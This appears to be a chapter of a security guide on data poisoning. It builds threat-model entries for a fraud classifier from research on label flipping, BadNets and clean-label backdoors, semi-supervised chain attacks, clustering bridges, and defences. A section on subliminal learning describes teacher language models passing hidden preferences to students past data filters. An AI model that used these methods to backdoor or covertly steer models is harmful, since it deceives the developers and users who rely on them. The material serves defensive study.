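At the inner level, the company trains its model as usual. Its engineers unknowingly include the planted example in the training set D_tr and find the parameters with the lowest loss. At the outer level, the attacker compares the models that different planted examples would produce and picks the example that leads to the most mistakes on D_val, a separate dataset. An attacker with a narrower aim would count only the mistakes they want, such as missed fraud at one merchant.

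Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation because every candidate example requires another round of training. The attacker also needs a lot of knowledge. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), an early study of optimised poisoning, assumes that the attacker knows the training data, an assumption it calls generally unrealistic but useful for finding the worst case. Many attacks therefore use shortcuts. This section first covers attackers who can change only labels, then those who can write whole examples or even run the training. Clean-label poisoning comes last because it needs no false labels, though the original version requires detailed knowledge of the model.

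### Changing only the labels

In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels of some training examples. Random flips are a weak attack. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. When they gave a fifth of the images random wrong labels, logistic regression lost 7 percentage points of accuracy, but a random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one.

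Label flips concentrated on one rare class can do far more damage. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a network to recognise six types of vehicle from Melbourne traffic recordings, then relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars. The retrained network classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The 48 relabelled recordings were 0.5% of all recordings but about 26% of the truck recordings in the training set.

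These figures need some caution. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings, so a program that always answered "car" would score almost as well as the network. Dahme also reports a version of the attack with 192 flipped truck labels, although the training set contained only about 182 trucks. Still, the steady accuracy has a general explanation. If a class makes up a share β of the data, getting every member of it wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most β. Fraud made up 1.3% of the eBay training set described earlier, so a filter that missed every fraudulent payment could still be 98.7% accurate.

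A company that measures how much fraud it catches would notice such a collapse, but it could still overlook a contractor who hides the fraud at one merchant. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues calls this subpopulation poisoning, which describes the contractor's attack better than the general category of targeted poisoning. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, and the number of false labels required grows with the size of the group, not with that of the whole data set. The taxonomy also cites a result showing that no defence can be guaranteed to stop such attacks.

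### Ruining the whole filter

An indiscriminate attack aims to make a system useless. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scored each word by how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Their attacker sent spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Users or the filter's operators correctly labelled these messages as spam, and the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

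The effect follows from the filter's arithmetic. Before smoothing, the score of a word w is

P(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain w, and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Suppose the filter has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 10 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.17. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.69, and the same messages raise the scores of thousands of other words.

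With 101 attack messages added to a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the spam filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from using the filter. When attack messages made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail, so counting only messages understates the size of the attack.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused version, in which a company floods a customer with spam containing words it expects in a rival's bid, so that the customer's filter blocks the bid. A dishonest merchant could similarly attack the payment company by arranging false disputes about a competitor's sales.

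Attackers have also tried to poison spam filters outside the laboratory. According to NIST, attackers sent millions of emails around 2016 in several attempts to poison Gmail's filter, hoping that later malicious messages would get through.

### Backdoors with changed labels

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays another company to train a model. The customer checks the model on a private test set and rejects it if the accuracy is too low, so a malicious trainer needs a model that passes this check and gives wrong outputs only when the trainer triggers them.

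To build a backdoor, the researchers copied some training images, added a small pattern to each copy and gave the copies a false label. The pattern appeared only with that label, so the network could easily reduce its loss by learning to recognise it. On handwritten digits, the error rate on normal images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. When the attack targeted a single digit, the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of the images with the pattern. The customer's test set contained no images with the pattern, so testing on it could not reveal the backdoor.

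In a second experiment, a network trained to recognise US traffic signs misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with a small added picture as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake with a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. Average accuracy on normal signs stayed close to that of a clean model, but in the version that used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on normal speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious.

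Simple models are also vulnerable to backdoors. Khan and Abusager added a white square to 5% of their training images and changed those images' labels. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% for all three classifiers on two data sets. On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked every time against the random forest, which had resisted random label flips best. The study used a visible trigger. It tested no poisoning rate below 5%, so it does not establish how few examples are enough.

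An attacker who controls only the labels can also plant a backdoor. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced one such attack, FLIP, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker first trains models on a copy of the data with an ordinary backdoor and records how they change during training. The attacker then uses an optimisation program to search for false labels that would make a new model change in the same way, even though its training images contain no trigger. With 1,500 labels (3%) changed, the trigger worked on 99.7% of test images from the chosen class. Another trigger, a small patch in the corner, worked only 32.4% of the time in Dey and Islam's experiment, compared with 99.9% in the original FLIP experiment.

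### Planted examples with correct labels

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can cause a chosen mistake without any false labels. The attacker starts with a target t, such as a particular picture of an aeroplane, and an ordinary picture b from the class the attacker wants the model to choose, such as frogs. The planted picture p is the solution to

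p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's internal representation of a picture just before its final decision, or its position in feature space. Minimising the first term moves the planted picture close to the aeroplane in feature space. The second term keeps it looking like the frog to a person, and β sets the balance between the two. An expert would correctly label the result "frog". Training then moves the network's decision boundary to put the planted picture on the frog side, and the aeroplane can end up there too because it is in almost the same position.

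When the researchers retrained only the last layer of a pre-trained network to tell dogs from fish, one planted picture among 1,801 training pictures changed the network's answer for the target in all 1,099 trials. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training pictures, so it could fit every picture. When the researchers retrained a whole network, its earlier layers adjusted to separate the planted picture from the target. The researchers then needed about 50 planted pictures, and the attack succeeded at most 60% of the time.

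The attack by Shafahi and colleagues also requires knowing the model and its parameters. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes the method as reliable in that white-box setting, but a picture that matches the target inside one network may not match it inside another.

Later clean-label backdoors require the attacker to know less. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a fixed formula for its trigger, so the attacker does not have to train a surrogate model. In the best case, its attack succeeded 95.72% of the time with 20 planted CIFAR-10 images, 0.04% of the training set. *HalluProbe* (2026) still describes clean-label backdoors as generally less effective than those that change labels. Even so, a defender can no longer assume that an attacker who cannot change labels needs to plant many images.

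It is less clear how well these methods would work on payments. A thief could make genuine purchases with their own card, and these would be correctly labeled "legitimate". But a payment has a limited number of fields, while a picture has thousands of pixels that can each change slightly. NIST notes that researchers have tested targeted clean-label attacks almost entirely on images, although clean-label backdoors have also worked against malware detectors.

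### The people who supply the labels

Dey and Islam point out that crowdsourcing lets outsiders control the labels but not the data itself. Dahme lists a compromised labelling company and a malicious employee among the possible attackers. Both descriptions fit the payment company's contractors, but other people influence its labels in different ways.

| Person | What they control | Attacks they could attempt |
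|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker or labelling contractor | Labels on other people's payments | Label flipping; a label-only backdoor |
| Cardholder who files a dispute | A payment and its label, for a few payments | Marking honest payments as fraud |
| Fraudster who uses their own cards | Payments, but not their labels | Clean-label poisoning |
| Company hired to train the model | The data, the labels and the training | Any of the attacks above, including BadNets |

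A label-only backdoor also requires someone to use the trigger later, so the contractor would have to work with a thief. Plain label flipping would be simpler, and anyone who knew about the merchant could profit from it.

Automated sources of labels can also be poisoned. Someone submitted many similar versions of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and checks them with antivirus programs. According to NIST, this caused the family to be misclassified.

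The same kinds of people write and grade the examples that developers use to fine-tune language models, which a later section covers.

### Where cleaning the data fails

An obvious defence is to find the false or planted examples and delete them. One common check compares each example with its nearest neighbours and flags it if most of them have a different label. Dey and Islam tested this check against FLIP on pictures of dogs and cats. They measured how often a randomly chosen false label was rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, where guessing would score 0.5. The check scored 0.546 when it compared pictures using the poisoned model's own features, and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had not been trained on the labels. Training on false labels had already moved the mislabelled pictures towards their false class in the poisoned model, so its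 features barely separated them from correctly labelled ones.

The payment company could use the same idea by training a separate model on payments without labels. However, Dey and Islam also found three problems that better features do not solve:

- A check can find more false labels and still give less protection. On the dog and cat pictures, a method called Confident Learning left 2.6 times as much attack success as the researchers' own check. It had a better detection score than that check on two of the four pairs of classes they tested.
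- Deletion has a cost. SPECTRE, a defence recommended by FLIP's creators, stopped one version of the attack but deleted 20% of every class. A company with 1,300 examples of fraud would lose 260 of them.
- An attacker who knows which check the defender uses can choose labels that pass it. The check that performed best against the ordinary attack was the first to fail against this one.

Outlier removal works only if poisoned examples are unusual, and some attacks make them typical. Beta Poisoning, which Gulciftci and Gursoy studied, places its examples near the centre of one class and gives them the other class's label. A filter that looks only for payments far from all others would keep them. Gulciftci and Gursoy built four defences, and two of them found every planted example without any false alarms. But they designed all four around this attack's pattern, so the result does not show that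 the defences would work against another attack.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a different test, Reject On Negative Impact, which trains the filter with and without each new message and discards messages that make the results much worse. This worked well against their huge spam messages. It would not work against Poison Frogs, which barely changes overall accuracy. Checking the labels would not work either, because they are correct. *SAGE* (2026) says that clean-label attacks in general survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

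### Partition-and-vote certification

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, take an approach that does not require finding the poison. It limits how much influence any training record can have:

1. A fixed rule assigns each record to one of k groups, using only the contents of that record.
2. The engineers train a separate model on each group, using a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data.
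3. All k models vote on each new payment, and the most common answer wins.

Adding or removing a record changes one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote on a payment, with 70 for "legitimate", 20 for "fraud" and 10 for "unclear". The most damaging thing one poisoned record can do is to move a vote from "legitimate" to "fraud", which reduces the lead of 50 by 2. After 24 such records the vote is 46 to 44, and the answer is still "legitimate". After 25 it is 45 to 45, and the result depends on the rule for breaking ties. In general, if the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the number of added or removed records that cannot change the answer is

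ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − τ)/2⌋

where τ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not. The symbols ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. In this example, ρ is 24 or 25.

Altering a record counts as two changes because it removes one record and adds another, possibly in a different group, so the guarantee covers only 12 altered records. But if the rule for assigning groups ignores labels, flipping a label affects only one group and counts as one change.

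The guarantee holds however the attacker chose the records. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool the models without poisoning. The guarantee is only that a limited amount of poisoning cannot change the answer, which may still be wrong.

Accuracy falls because each model learns from a small part of the data. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST, with 60,000 training images) and on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many changes the system could withstand while still classifying half of the test images correctly.

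| Data and type of attack | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, any change to the data | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits, any change to the data | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, any change to the data | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any change to the data | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 50 | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

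For comparison, a single network trained on all the CIFAR-10 data in Dey and Islam's experiments reached about 92.6%, although it had a different design. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 weakened each model so much that both accuracy and the guarantee fell. The results for label flips are much better because every model can also learn from all the images without their labels. The label-flip version is safe only if the images are trustworthy.

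The payment company would struggle to use this defence against its contractor. Even a unanimous vote of k models withstands at most k/2 changes, so a guarantee against 500 flipped labels requires at least 1,000 models. If the company had 100,000 labelled payments, each model would train on about 100. If 1.3% of the payments were fraudulent, each model would have only one or two examples of fraud.

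Fraud data can also break the assumption that one record affects one group. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to connected data, but only if changing one item cannot move another to a different group or affect the data in it. Many fraud filters use features such as the number of payments from a card in the past day. A single planted payment would change that number for other payments, so it could influence several models. The company would have to put payments that affect one another in the same group.

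One improvement to partition-and-vote, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), reuses each record in several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs n clean examples to learn a task, no defence can tolerate much more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If this unproven conjecture is right, partition-and-vote is already close to the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient models.

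### The threat-model entry for the labelled fraud classifier

The original entry gave the contractor a budget of 500 labels. That is 0.5% of all the labels, but about 38% of the roughly 1,300 fraud labels if 1.3% of payments are fraudulent. A single merchant is unlikely to account for that much of the fraud, so the contractor may need far fewer. A better budget is a share of the fraud labels at that merchant, and Dahme's result suggests that a quarter should be one of the shares tested.

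For some models, engineers can calculate how many training labels an attacker must flip to change a prediction. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows how to do this for a type of support vector machine classifier. The classifier's prediction depends on a sum with one term for each training label, and flipping a label reverses the sign of its term. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels with the largest terms until those terms add up to more than half of the total. If the total is 10 and the two largest terms are 3 and 2.5, two flips are enough to change the prediction.

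In the revised entry, 40 of the fraudulent payments in the training set were at the merchant the contractor chose. This number is invented, like the other company figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | 100,000 labels, "fraud" or "legitimate", from analysts, contractors and disputes |
| Who can change it | A contractor who labels disputed payments and knows the labelling rules but not the model |
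| Attack budget | Up to 40 labels: 0.04% of all labels, about 3% of the fraud labels and 100% of those at the merchant |
| Attacker's goal | Integrity: future fraud at that merchant passes as legitimate |
| Visible symptom | Card issuers keep reporting fraud at the merchant, but the contractor's labels show little or none; overall accuracy hardly changes |
| Test | In copies of the data, flip 4, 10, 20 and 40 of the merchant's fraud labels. Retrain each time, and measure how much fraud at the merchant passes, using test payments that the contractor did not label. Compare the results with a model retrained on the original labels |

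## Semi-supervised learning: attacks through unlabelled data

Two analysts check each of the 1,000 labels used to train the payment company's semi-supervised filter, but nobody checks the 1,000,000 unlabelled payments. The filter predicts labels for these payments during training, and a thief who can make payments can try to influence those predictions.

### How a guess becomes a label

FixMatch, one of the most accurate algorithms in the studies below, uses pseudo-labels with a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, it would treat payments like this:

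1. The model trains on the labelled payments.
2. It estimates how likely each unlabelled payment is to be fraud. Suppose it gives payment A a 97% chance of being legitimate and payment B an 80% chance.
3. Payment A passes the threshold, so training treats it as if an analyst had labelled it "legitimate". Payment B has no effect yet.
4. Training on payment A makes the model more confident about similar payments. If B is one of them, its figure may rise to 96%, and B then gets a label too.

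These steps overlap and repeat many times. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, write the loss for a batch of m unlabelled examples as

(1/m) Σ_b 1[max(q_b) ≥ τ] · H(ŷ_b, q_b)

Here q_b is the model's list of probabilities for example b, τ is the threshold and ŷ_b is the most probable label. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the highest probability reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. H is small when the model gives ŷ_b a high probability. The formula does not use the true label, so a confident wrong guess counts as much as a confident right one.

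FixMatch also uses data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data. It predicts a picture's label from a lightly altered copy, then trains the model to predict the same label for a heavily altered one. The method is appealing because it reaches about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with labels on only 40 of the 50,000 training pictures.

### Carrying a label along a chain

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) shows how an attacker can use this process to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. The attacker knows the network type, the training algorithm and some of the labelled examples, and can add unlabelled pictures, up to 1% of the total.

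Suppose the attacker wants a particular picture of a truck, x\*, to come out as "bird". Adding the truck to the unlabelled data achieves nothing, because the model will probably guess "truck". The attacker therefore picks a correctly labelled bird, x′, and adds a series of blends between the two pictures:

x_α = (1 − α) · x′ + α · x\*, with α rising from 0 to 1

The model soon learns that x′ is a bird. The first blend looks almost the same as x′, so it gets the pseudo-label "bird" and becomes a training example. That makes the model more confident that the second blend is a bird, and the process repeats through the remaining blends until the model labels the truck a bird too. In one run, the model learned to classify x′ as a bird after about ten passes through the data and began to misclassify the truck at around the eightieth. Carlini adapted the idea from earlier attacks on clustering,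 which place points between two clusters to merge them.

The experiments covered seven algorithms and three sets of pictures: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10, which has 1,000 labelled pictures and 100,000 unlabelled ones. Most settings had only eight trials, because one FixMatch run took 20 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10. Against FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in seven of eight trials with 0.1% poison, or about 50 pictures. Averaged over the three most accurate algorithms, it succeeded 67% of the time at 0.1% and 91% of the time at 0.5%. The poisoned models kept their normal accuracy on the test set.

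The 67% is a better guide than the seven out of eight, because eight trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Seven successes are consistent with a true rate between about 47% and nearly 100%. Carlini also chose the spacing of the blends by comparing eleven options in this same setting. The next best option succeeded five times and the worst never did. A larger experiment, with 1,600 pairs of pictures and shortened training, succeeded 51% of the time. The rate ranged from 85% for some desired labels, such as "bird", to 25% for "horse", and Carlini could not explain why some pictures were much easier to attack than others.

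An attacker who knows none of the training examples has to guess where to start the chain. About half of these attacks succeeded at 1% poison. The target received some wrong label in every trial, but this would not carry over to a fraud filter. The two ends of the chain usually get the same label, and with only two labels available, that label may well be "fraud", in which case the filter still catches the thief. But a thief can guess, without seeing the training data, that it contains ordinary supermarket payments labelled "legitimate".

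All of these experiments used images, which can be blended smoothly. A thief can raise the amount of a payment in small steps, but the type of merchant has no intermediate values between supermarket and jeweller. The experiments don't show whether a label would spread from one type to the other.

Continuing to train an existing model may help the attacker. When Carlini did this and let the attacker see the model's parameters, the attacker could start the chain much closer to the target, and the attack succeeded in eight of ten trials. A company that updates its model this way therefore has an extra reason to keep the parameters secret.

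### Why more accurate algorithms were easier to attack

Carlini compared the attack's success against seven algorithms. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three newest, FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch, which were also the most accurate. It rarely succeeded against the four older ones, which reached only about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To check whether accuracy was the reason, Carlini used smaller models and less training to lower the accuracy of the three new algorithms to between 70% and 80%. The attack then succeeded less often.

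Carlini's explanation is that better algorithms learn more from unlabelled data, including whatever an attacker has put there. The attack may also work better on the newer algorithms because Carlini developed it mainly on them, though he thinks this is unlikely because the attack is so simple.

More labels make a model more accurate, and in these tests they also tended to make it safer from poisoning. The table shows how many of eight attacks succeeded when 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

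| Algorithm | CIFAR-10: 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels | SVHN: 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| UDA | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

With more labels, the model has less to infer, but the benefit against this attack is clear only for MixMatch and UDA on CIFAR-10. FixMatch gained no protection from a hundred times as many labels. The payment company might reasonably pay for more labels to improve its filter, but it should not rely on them to stop this attack.

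### A backdoor built from correct guesses

Carlini's attack changes a model's answer for one picture. Shejwalkar and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would make a model misclassify any picture carrying a trigger. Their attacker knows which semi-supervised algorithm the victim uses, but does not know the network's design and has none of its training data.

Their attack adds a faint trigger pattern to pictures that belong to the attacker's target class, such as horses, and puts them in the unlabelled data. As the model improves, it correctly labels them "horse". It then trains on these pseudo-labels and learns that the pattern, which is simpler than the shape of a horse, also means "horse". An analyst who checked a sample of pseudo-labels might spot the far end of Carlini's chain, but would find nothing wrong here because every pseudo-label in this attack can be correct.

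The trigger has to survive augmentation, and a small patch in one corner, like those in ordinary backdoor attacks, often disappears when training crops a picture or covers part of it. The researchers therefore used a faint grid that repeats across the whole picture, so that any remaining piece contains the pattern. Against FixMatch on CIFAR-10, with 100 poisoned pictures (0.2% of the training data), the patch worked 10.1% of the time and the grid 88.1%.

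Supervised models trained with the same strong augmentation also resisted the patch, which worked 0% of the time on CIFAR-10. But Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a carefully computed trigger, worked on them 99.5% of the time and never on FixMatch. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that augmentation disturbs the computed trigger too much for a semi-supervised model to assign the poisoned picture the label the attacker needs. In supervised learning, the picture already comes with that label.

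The grid's attack success rate was above 80% in 14 of the 18 combinations of data set and algorithm, and between about 50% and 57% in the other four. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The success rate declined once the poisoned share passed about 0.4% of the data, because the model gave some of the poisoned pictures other labels and so linked the pattern to several classes.

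### Defences and attackers who know about them

Having a person review every unlabelled payment would work, but at that point the company might as well label them. Carlini instead looked for signs of the chain in the training process. An ordinary unlabelled picture is affected by many others, whereas each picture in the chain depends mostly on its neighbours in the chain. The defence works in four steps:

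1. After each pass through the data, record the model's prediction for every unlabelled picture.
2. Calculate how much each prediction changed since the previous pass.
3. For each picture, find the five others whose changes best match its own one pass earlier.
4. Remove pictures that follow those five unusually closely, then train again.

This separated every poisoned picture from every clean one when the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, it still caught all the poison but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean pictures. It requires training twice. The clean pictures that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, which can be removed from a picture collection without harm. A payment company has millions of near-duplicates, such as monthly subscriptions and train fares, and would need to check how removing them would affect the filter.

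Carlini did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it, and he expected future attacks to defeat it. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried five other defences against their backdoor attack. The most effective at removing the backdoor lowered the attack success rate against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 64.0%.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) did much better in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* with a defence called Backdoor Invalidator. It blurs the pictures, which weakens fine patterns such as the grid. Early in training, it teaches the model which classes an unlabelled picture does *not* belong to, because a trigger that points to one class is less useful for ruling out all the others. Later it blends unlabelled pictures with labelled ones from other classes, so that the trigger is no longer tied to a single label. The researchers report that the defence cut the average attack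 success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%.

That average appears to cover only the two attacks that worked well without the defence. The other three attacks in the main comparison succeeded at most 36% of the time even without it. The defence can also reduce accuracy, which the paper's summary doesn't mention. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 65.4% in the test with the grid trigger. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.1% with four labels per class, compared with 93.4% with 400. Needing plenty of labels is a drawback because people choose semi-supervised learning when labels are scarce.

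Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about their defence either. Such an attacker might look for a trigger that survives blurring, although the other two parts of the defence do not depend on the trigger being finely detailed. Both defences have therefore been shown to work only against attackers unaware of them, and the best check for false labels in the previous section failed against attackers who knew about it.

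Little of Backdoor Invalidator would work for the fraud filter without changes. Payments cannot be blurred, though the company could round the amounts. With only two labels, learning that a payment is "not fraud" is the same as learning that it is "legitimate", so the second part of the defence would do nothing.

### When another model supplies the labels

Developers now often train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), a practice called distillation. As with pseudo-labels, no person wrote the answers that the student learns from. Filtering out bad answers may not be enough protection, because some of what the student learns may not be visible in any answer.

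Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) that started this line of research. A language model instructed to love owls (the teacher) generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out any reference to the trait, then trained a second copy of the model (the student) on the sequences. The student also came to prefer owls. The effect also appeared with computer code and written reasoning, but mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

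Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. In their account, a student with the same internals can best imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also affects its answers about animals. The same direction means something else in a different model, so the trait does not transfer.

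In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time with matching instructions and 12.9% of the time with no instructions.

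A deliberate attack can be more robust than the accidental effect. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to ordinary questions. After filtering, the answers looked merely concise, but students from other model families still picked up the preference. The strength of the effect varied widely. When the hidden favourite was Ronald Reagan, one student named him 96% of the time and another 6%. The attack survived all 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model rewrote every answer. Audits of the trained student sometimes detected the attack.

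*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attributes this transfer between different models to the breadth of the questions. Filtering the text may not be enough even if the student never sees the teacher's writing. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers still acquired a hidden trait through the scores that another model gave them. More hopefully, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies hidden traits from the changes to the student's parameters, without needing the training data.

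The parallel with pseudo-labels holds in one important respect, which is that whoever can influence the model that supplies the answers can influence the model that learns from them. But Carlini's attacker controls only the unlabelled examples and relies on the victim's own model to mislabel them, while the attacker in *Phantom Transfer* controls the teacher, like a dishonest labelling contractor. Carlini also needed to poison just 0.1% of the unlabelled data, whereas Draganov and colleagues mostly used data sets that were entirely poisoned. They found that success depended on the poisoned share, with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A stranger who adds a few examples to a large collection could therefore manage Carlini's attack but probably not the one in *Phantom Transfer*.

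The payment company faces the second risk only if it buys labels or synthetic payments from a supplier that generates them with a model. The company should then add the supplier to the list of people who can change the learning signal, and record which model produced each label. These experiments used language models that learn from long texts, so it is unclear how much of a hidden trait could pass through labels limited to "fraud" or "legitimate".

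### The threat-model entry for the semi-supervised fraud filter

The attack budget is the hardest field to fill in. Carlini's attack succeeded at almost the same rate with 0.1% of the data on CIFAR-10, about 50 pictures, as with 0.1% on SVHN, about 600. This suggests that the share matters more than the count, which would put the thief's budget at 1,000 payments. But the two data sets differ in other ways, so the company should start its tests at 50 payments.

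| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | 1,000 checked labels, and the filter's own pseudo-labels for 1,000,000 unlabelled payments |
| Who can change it | A thief with several cards and a merchant account, who can make payments but not label them, and who can guess what an ordinary legitimate payment looks like |
| Attack budget | 50 to 5,000 payments: 0.005% to 0.5% of the unlabelled data, and none of the labels |
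| Attacker's goal | Integrity: one kind of stolen-card payment passes as legitimate |
| Visible symptom | During training, the pseudo-labels of a series of similar payments change to "legitimate" one after another; later, cardholders dispute payments of that kind; overall accuracy hardly changes |
| Test | In copies of the data, add 50, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 simulated payments that lead in small steps from a legitimate payment to a known type of fraud. Retrain, and measure how much fraud of that type passes. Repeat with many different starting points and targets, and compare with copies that contain the same number of ordinary extra payments |

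The company should then repeat the test with a limit on how many unlabelled payments any one card or merchant can contribute. If the limit is ten per card, a thief needs 100 cards to contribute 1,000 payments. The merchant limit matters too, because the thief may own the shop. The simulated thief should know both limits and spread the payments accordingly.

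## Unsupervised learning: attacks on clustering and anomaly detection

Anyone who makes payments through a company can change what its anomaly detector learns without altering any labels. This section covers attacks on clustering and anomaly detection, and the next covers large models trained on unlabeled web pages.

### What changes without labels

In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Ariu and colleagues (2013) found that two parts of an attacker model designed for classifiers did not fit clustering.

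An attacker can strike a classifier during training or afterwards, but a clustering algorithm has no separate test phase. It takes a set of data and returns groups, so the attacker has to alter that data. A complete fraud detection system can have a test phase, because it may use an anomaly detector to judge new payments or assign each new payment to the nearest existing cluster.

Integrity also has to be defined differently for clustering, because there is no "malicious" class whose members could pass as legitimate. Biggio and colleagues therefore define an integrity attack as changing how the algorithm groups particular points while disturbing the other groups as little as possible. An availability attack makes the whole clustering as bad as possible.

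To find the worst case, Biggio and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings. They limit what the attacker can do by capping the number of added points, or the distance d_max by which the attacker can move each disguised point, since altered malware still has to work. They then define two attacks:

- **Poisoning** adds points to maximise d(C, C′).
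- **Obfuscation** disguises the attacker's own points to minimise d(Cᵗ, C′).

C is the clustering without the attack, C′ is the clustering with it, and Cᵗ is the one the attacker wants. The distance d grows with the number of pairs of points that share a group in one clustering but not in the other. "Poisoning" here covers only attacks that aim to ruin the whole result, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

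### Building a bridge between clusters

The experiments used single-linkage clustering, which was common in security work. It starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by their nearest members. An engineer then chooses a cut-off distance, and the algorithm undoes any merge between groups farther apart than that.

Suppose two clusters are 10 units apart at their closest, and neighbouring points inside each are 1 unit apart. Any cut-off between 1 and 10 separates the clusters. An attacker adds nine points in a line across the gap, 1 unit apart. The largest gap between the clusters is now 1 unit, the same as inside them, so no cut-off can separate the clusters without breaking them up. If the engineer had fixed the cut-off at 3 units, three evenly spaced points would have been enough to join the clusters, because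 they leave gaps of 2.5 units.

The number of points needed to merge two clusters depends on the width of the gap between them, not on their size. Nine points would merge two clusters of a million points each, so an attack budget stated only as a share of the data would badly understate this risk. Carlini adapted this idea to semi-supervised learning.

Biggio and colleagues tested bridging on 475 malware samples, which they grouped by six features of the programs' web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. Security companies can use such groups to write detection rules. With 25 added points, 5% of the total, the best attacks raised the number of clusters to about 20 to 25, from an original number that the paper gives as about nine in one place and three in another. Randomly chosen points did no damage, because the algorithm put each one in its own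 cluster.

The effect was much stronger on 990 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, which began as three clusters. Adding about two images, 0.2% of the data, produced 100 clusters, the maximum allowed in the experiment. The clusters broke up because the algorithm could choose a new cut-off after each added point. Only a lower cut-off would separate the bridged digits, and it also split each digit into fragments. The fragments rarely mixed different digits. This fragmentation could still help a fraud gang, because its payments would look like dozens of small, unrelated patterns.

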